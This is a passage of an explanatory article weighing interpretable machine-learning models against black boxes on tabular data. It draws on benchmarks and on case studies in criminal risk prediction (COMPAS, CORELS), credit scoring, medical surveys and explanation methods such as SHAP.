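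BeyondArena compares 11 models, and linear or logistic regression is the only one that most people would call interpretable, so it doesn't estimate the gap for EBMs. It does show which black boxes an interpretable model should be compared with. Tabular foundation models were significantly better than all other models on 50% of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on a further 20%. They did best on small tables with random splits. Tuned gradient boosting and conventional neural networks were stronger on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on groups absent from the training data.

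Foundation models also did worse on time-ordered data, but many of those datasets were large, and time order made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for size. A newer model, TabPFN-3, which they included in some of these analyses, also fell far behind on the 22 largest datasets. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

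These results do not test Hand's claim that simple models hold up better when conditions change, but Dimitriadis and colleagues tested something close to it. They removed a connected region from the middle of each training set and tested the models on the cases in that region, as if an analyst had to price medium-sized apartments after seeing only small and large ones. They used an algorithm to search for regions that were especially hard to predict. They then compared their all-pairs GAM with LightGBM on the 22 datasets that remained after they excluded those on which both models failed or both did very well.

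The GAM's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets accounted for over 60% of the total, and the median difference was 0.12. This is reasonable evidence that smooth curves fill gaps in the data better than boosted trees, whose predictions move in steps. The result may not extend to EBMs, which build their curves from small trees. It also doesn't address Hand's concern about changes in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

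### The newest foundation models

Black boxes have improved since TabArena's 2025 table, and TabPFN-3.5 now leads the benchmark. When the best model improves, every other model's improvability rises, even if its own predictions stay the same. If a new model had 10% less error than the previous best on every dataset, the EBM's improvability would rise from 15% to 23.5%, because 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. In the earlier illustration, the best AUC would rise from 0.915 to 0.9235 while the EBM's stayed at 0.900. The gap between an EBM and the best model available today is therefore probably larger than the 2025 figures show.

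A test by AIMultiple, a technology research company, gives a rough idea of the current gap for linear models. On datasets with up to 1,000 rows and only numerical columns, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.937 for the best foundation model, LimiX-2. LimiX-2's error was therefore 28% lower, close to TabArena's 31% for linear models. On small datasets that also had categorical columns, logistic regression averaged only 0.775. A linear model's accuracy can depend heavily on how the software converts categories into numbers, so data preparation may explain part of this drop.

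AIMultiple also found foundation models ahead on large numerical datasets, with an average AUC of 0.996 for TabPFN-3.5 and 0.970 for XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. AIMultiple tested newer models than BeyondArena and counted datasets as large above 10,000 rows rather than 100,000, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Between 10,000 and 100,000 rows, BeyondArena also found foundation models competitive. An analyst who has a million rows, or who needs predictions for new hospitals, should still include a tuned gradient boosting model when measuring how much less accurate an interpretable model would be.

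## Do interpretable models hold up in justice, credit and medicine?

Benchmark averages don't show how much accuracy a court or a hospital would lose by choosing an interpretable model, because they mix data as different as loan records and airfoil noise. Rudin argues that for decisions that can seriously affect people's lives, there is usually no loss. Some of the data behind such decisions are public, so researchers can check this claim one field at a time.

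### Rudin's argument

Rudin limits the claim to structured data with meaningful variables, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. She writes that complex methods often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules on such data, if the analyst has prepared the variables well. Changing the settings of one algorithm can matter more than switching to another. She makes an exception for raw data such as pixels and sound files, where the choice of algorithm has a large effect. She also allows that some high-stakes problem might need a complete black box, but says she has not yet found one.

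Rudin goes further and argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. Benchmarks compare algorithms on fixed data, but in practice an analyst can study a first model, find and correct mistakes in the data, and fit a new one. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. By studying the models, the researchers found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse.

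This is one project, described by someone who worked on it, and Rudin does not mention another team that tried the same with black boxes. An analyst could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the cleaned data. The example therefore supports fitting an interpretable model at some stage more than it supports using one to make the final predictions.

Rudin also objects to keeping a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and its readers may not know which cases those are. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin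 replies that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, which the reporters' model could not capture. Suppose that scores fall steeply up to the age of 30 and then level off. A straight line fitted to them is too low for the youngest people, so a group with many young members appears to get extra points for group membership. ProPublica's model therefore can't show whether COMPAS uses race in some hidden way.

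### Predicting new arrests

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of a black box that a simple model can match. The simple model comes from CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for each rule. For data from Broward County, Florida, it found this list:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
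2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In cross-validation on 6,907 people, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

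COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. According to Rudin, experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. It is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated. The result suggests that courts gain no accuracy from paying for a secret model with more than 130 inputs, but it provides little evidence about complex models that software has fitted to data.

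A random forest, a support vector machine and a boosting method provide a better comparison, and their accuracy on the same data did not differ significantly from that of the rule lists. But these methods ran with default settings and received ages and prior offenses only as broad categories, so they could not use finer detail. The result is more convincing because Rudin cites other research in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate for many types of crime.

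Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two variables, age and the number of previous convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which uses 137. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the accuracies as 67% for the two-variable model and 65% for COMPAS. Farid called the resulting pattern "kind of obvious". A logistic regression with seven variables was right 66.6% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, so the five extra variables did not improve accuracy.

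Dressel and Farid also found that online volunteers predicted about as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated this experiment and then changed the outcome to be predicted from any new arrest to an arrest for a violent crime. The volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

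| Outcome | Share arrested | Predicting "no" for everyone | Volunteers | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 52% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 89% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

An accuracy of 89% for violent crime is no better than predicting that nobody will be arrested, even though it sounds much better than 68%. When an outcome is rare, hardly anyone's risk exceeds 50%, so any sensible model predicts "no" for almost everyone. Two models can then have the same accuracy even if one is much better at ranking people by risk.

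When Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each person, such as education, employment and drug use, the accuracy of their logistic regression barely changed but its rankings improved. In one state, where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the regression ranked as riskiest contained 80% of those who returned, compared with 74% for an existing checklist and 58% for volunteers, who received no feedback in this part of the experiment. An agency that has to decide whom to supervise could therefore get worse rankings by using only age and convictions. This is evidence against very short models but not against interpretable ones, since the regression and the checklist are both fairly readable.

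A readable model is not automatically fair either. In the Broward County data, the CORELS rule lists and COMPAS had similar patterns of error, and both wrongly predicted a new arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The reason is easier to investigate with the rule lists, because they use only age, sex and prior offenses. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can then debate whether a court should use those facts.

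Judges also need to know what a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge who reads the four rules can see that the charge is missing and consider it separately.

### Deciding who gets credit

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in explainable machine learning. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues instead submitted an additive model that people could read as a whole, and it won one of the prizes.

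In the slides *Interpretable Machine Learning @ Duke*, Rudin compares newer models on the same data, which cover about 10,000 loan applicants and 23 variables, such as the number of recent credit inquiries and the share of the credit limit in use. The software turns the variables into 1,917 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant uses at least 30% of the limit. It then selects a few questions and gives each a weight. If the weights are 0.3 for using at least 30% of the limit and 0.4 for at least 60%, an applicant who uses 70% gets both, for a total of 0.7. The weights for one variable therefore add up to a curve with steps, which makes the model a GAM.

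| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate black box (boosted trees) | 73% | – |
| Black box with the highest AUC (neural network) | – | 0.80 |
| Additive model with 21 yes-or-no questions | 72.3% | 0.790 |
| Decision tree with 10 leaves | 71.7% | – |

The interpretable models are nearly as accurate as the black boxes, though Rudin's slides describe them as equally accurate. The additive model makes about 7 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the boosted trees, and the tree makes about 13 more. The additive model's accuracy varied by about 1.2 percentage points between repeated tests, so a single test could not reliably detect a gap of 0.7 points. The gap could still be real, because a data split that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others too. On TabArena's much larger credit dataset, the gap was also small, with an EBM's AUC only 0.002 below that of the best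 method.

One of the 23 variables is an "external risk estimate", which appears to be a score that someone else calculated. If so, part of the interpretable model's accuracy comes from an input that its readers cannot examine. An applicant who learns that her external score was too low still doesn't know what to change.

Lenders often have to justify refusals but not approvals, and Rudin describes a type of model that suits this. It refuses a loan if the applicant meets any combination of conditions on a list, such as a short credit history together with at least one bad debt. The list could have hundreds of combinations, but a refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied to her, which gives her a short and accurate reason. A regulator checking the whole model would still have to read the full list.

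### Medical records and surveys

Logistic regression has long been a standard tool for medical prediction, so researchers have often compared it with newer methods. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies containing 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two did not differ in AUC on average. The other 137 had a higher risk of bias, for example because the researchers had tested the models improperly. In those, machine learning had a higher AUC on average, by a margin equivalent to an increase from 0.75 to 0.81.

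This pattern fits Rudin's complaint that reviewers often reject papers reporting small gains, which encourages researchers to choose favorable datasets and put less effort into tuning the older methods. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage in medicine may have come from such comparisons.

The review does not prove that the methods are equally good. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the low-bias result would be consistent with an average machine learning AUC between about 0.71 and 0.78. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning, and these are often less accurate than the best black boxes. Half the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and small samples favor simple models.

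A recent study avoids most of these problems. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on 442,067 responses to a US health survey. The models had to identify the 5.7% of respondents who had ever been told they had had a heart attack. Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs of around 0.89, and the researchers suspected target leakage, which occurs when a model uses information that exists only because the outcome has already happened. They removed the variables for an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and for having had a chest CT scan. Doctors may well have recorded the diagnosis or ordered the scan because of the heart attack.

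| Model | AUC with all 39 variables | AUC without the two variables |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL, a tabular foundation model | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two variables lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, which is 11 times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. A hospital that compared a black box trained with the leaky variables (0.893) to an EBM trained without them (0.843) would see a large trade-off, but it would come from the leak and not from interpretability. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

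The leak inflated the interpretable models' results just as much. A reader might have noticed that the EBM relied on chest scans, but only someone who knew why doctors order them could tell that this was a problem. Some leakage may remain, because the survey also asks about general health, which a heart attack can worsen. The models identify people who have already had a heart attack, and they could be less accurate at predicting who will have one.

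Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM's form to correct an unfair result. With a single cut-off for everyone, the EBM detected 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75% of the women. They reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to 1 by editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting the starting score for each group. A separate cut-off for each sex worked about as well, both for the EBM and for XGBoost, a black box. The EBM's advantage was that it showed where sex entered the predictions, mostly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

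### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Noise in the outcomes narrows the gap between simple and complex models, and this alone could explain why all these comparisons have close results. Scientific American reports that the studies of re-offending have mixed results on whether algorithms outperform people, but consistently show that neither comes close to perfect prediction.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested this on a large scale. Its data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organizers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables covering the child's life up to age nine. The teams could use any method to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced.

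The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 means that it is less than 3% smaller. Simple regressions with four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the best entries.

None of the models explained much, so the comparison does not show that four variables explain a child's life as well as 13,000. The outcomes may depend heavily on chance, events after age nine, or things the study never measured. The teams also had far more variables than families, which makes complicated patterns very hard to learn. With data on a million families, the complex models might have been more accurate than the four-variable model.

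The reason doesn't matter much to a court or welfare office that has to act now, because a short model does about as well as any other on the available data. But the result does not carry over to problems where good prediction is possible. The fact that simple models match black boxes in predicting evictions is little evidence of how they compare in reading heart scans.

### What a small difference is worth

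Even an AUC difference of 0.01 can affect many people. Suppose a lender wants to catch a certain share of future defaulters. The model will then correctly approve some share of the good borrowers, and the AUC is the average of that share over every target the lender might choose. In the FICO data, the additive model's AUC is 0.01 lower than that of the best black box. Among a million borrowers who would repay, it would therefore wrongly refuse about 10,000 more, on average.

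The same calculation applies to screening for heart disease. If a health service screened 100 million adults with the same rate of past heart attacks as in the survey, about 94 million would not have had one. TabICL's lead of 0.001 over the EBM would spare about 94,000 of them a false alarm. Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance to ignore differences of up to 0.005, which corresponds to more than 470,000 false alarms. That margin is reasonable for comparing methods, but a health service might not consider the two models equal.

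These figures are averages across cut-offs, but an organization uses only one, and there the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed. A small lead may also disappear once the models are in use. When the researchers applied their models to the following year's survey, the AUCs shifted by up to 0.002, more than the gap between the EBM and TabICL.

Rudin suggests that governments consider banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A company could avoid such a ban by finding that its black box was ahead by 0.001, unless the law set a minimum lead. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The people affected could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using the black box.

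### Keeping the black box

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation is not necessarily better than one that has passed careful tests. London would apply the same standard to diagnostic models, because refusing to use a more accurate black box means more missed or delayed diagnoses.

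London's argument is strongest when a trial has tested what happens to patients whose doctors use the model. Accuracy on held-out records is a weaker test, since it would not have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia models. The argument also depends on the black box being clearly more accurate, so it gives a hospital hardly any reason to prefer TabICL to an EBM for the heart survey.

A hospital might hope to use an accurate black box and explain its predictions afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a black box's behaviour such explanations capture. They used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input variables. For each variable, they sorted the training cases into 20 groups by value, averaged the SHAP amounts in each group and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they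 read one number from each curve and added them up. If the curves describe the black box well, the total should be close to the black box's prediction.

The table shows average AUCs for the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, which include breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease, but also spam and wine quality.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of four types of black box | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
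| Model rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The rebuilt model keeps about 95% of the black box's advantage over guessing, only slightly more than the 92% that a linear model keeps without any black box. The rebuilt model was also a less faithful copy than its AUC suggests. Across the study's 13 real datasets, it reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. LIME, another popular explanation method, reproduced 54%.

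Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the GAM and the black boxes to interactions between variables, which separate curves can't show. Curves used to explain a black box therefore leave out what makes it more accurate. A doctor who will only look at one curve per variable could use the GAM instead, because its curves produce its predictions. The GAM's AUC is 0.017 lower, which means about 20% more ranking errors, though adding a few pair terms might recover some of that. If the extra errors would harm patients, the hospital has a reason to keep the black box despite the incomplete explanation.

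### Where black boxes are clearly ahead

Neural networks clearly beat logistic regression on tabular data in the original pneumonia research, but black-box models outperform interpretable ones more consistently on non-tabular data.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, accept that interpretable models can match black boxes in predicting re-offending, but point out that machine learning helps most when the data are unstructured. Their best example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the structure of proteins. They see no real dilemma in choosing the most accurate model there, because researchers don't yet understand how proteins fold and can check the predictions by experiment.

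Medical images are a harder case because doctors want both accuracy and reasons. Neural networks can be much more accurate than interpretable models on such images, as one was on Herm and colleagues' brain scans, but part of this advantage can come from incidental features of the data. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. The word is not direct evidence about a patient's lungs, and the network could be much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment.

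Rudin's solution for images is to redesign the neural network. She and her colleagues built one that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks they based it on. A team that included some of the same researchers later used this approach for breast lesions on mammograms, and Grote and Buchholz report that its accuracy comes close to the state of the art.

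They also note that this changes what "interpretable" means. A person can use the CORELS list without a computer, but nobody could calculate by hand how similar two patches of an X-ray are. The radiologist can see which earlier lesion the model rated as similar and reject a comparison that makes no medical sense, but a deep neural network still calculates the similarity.
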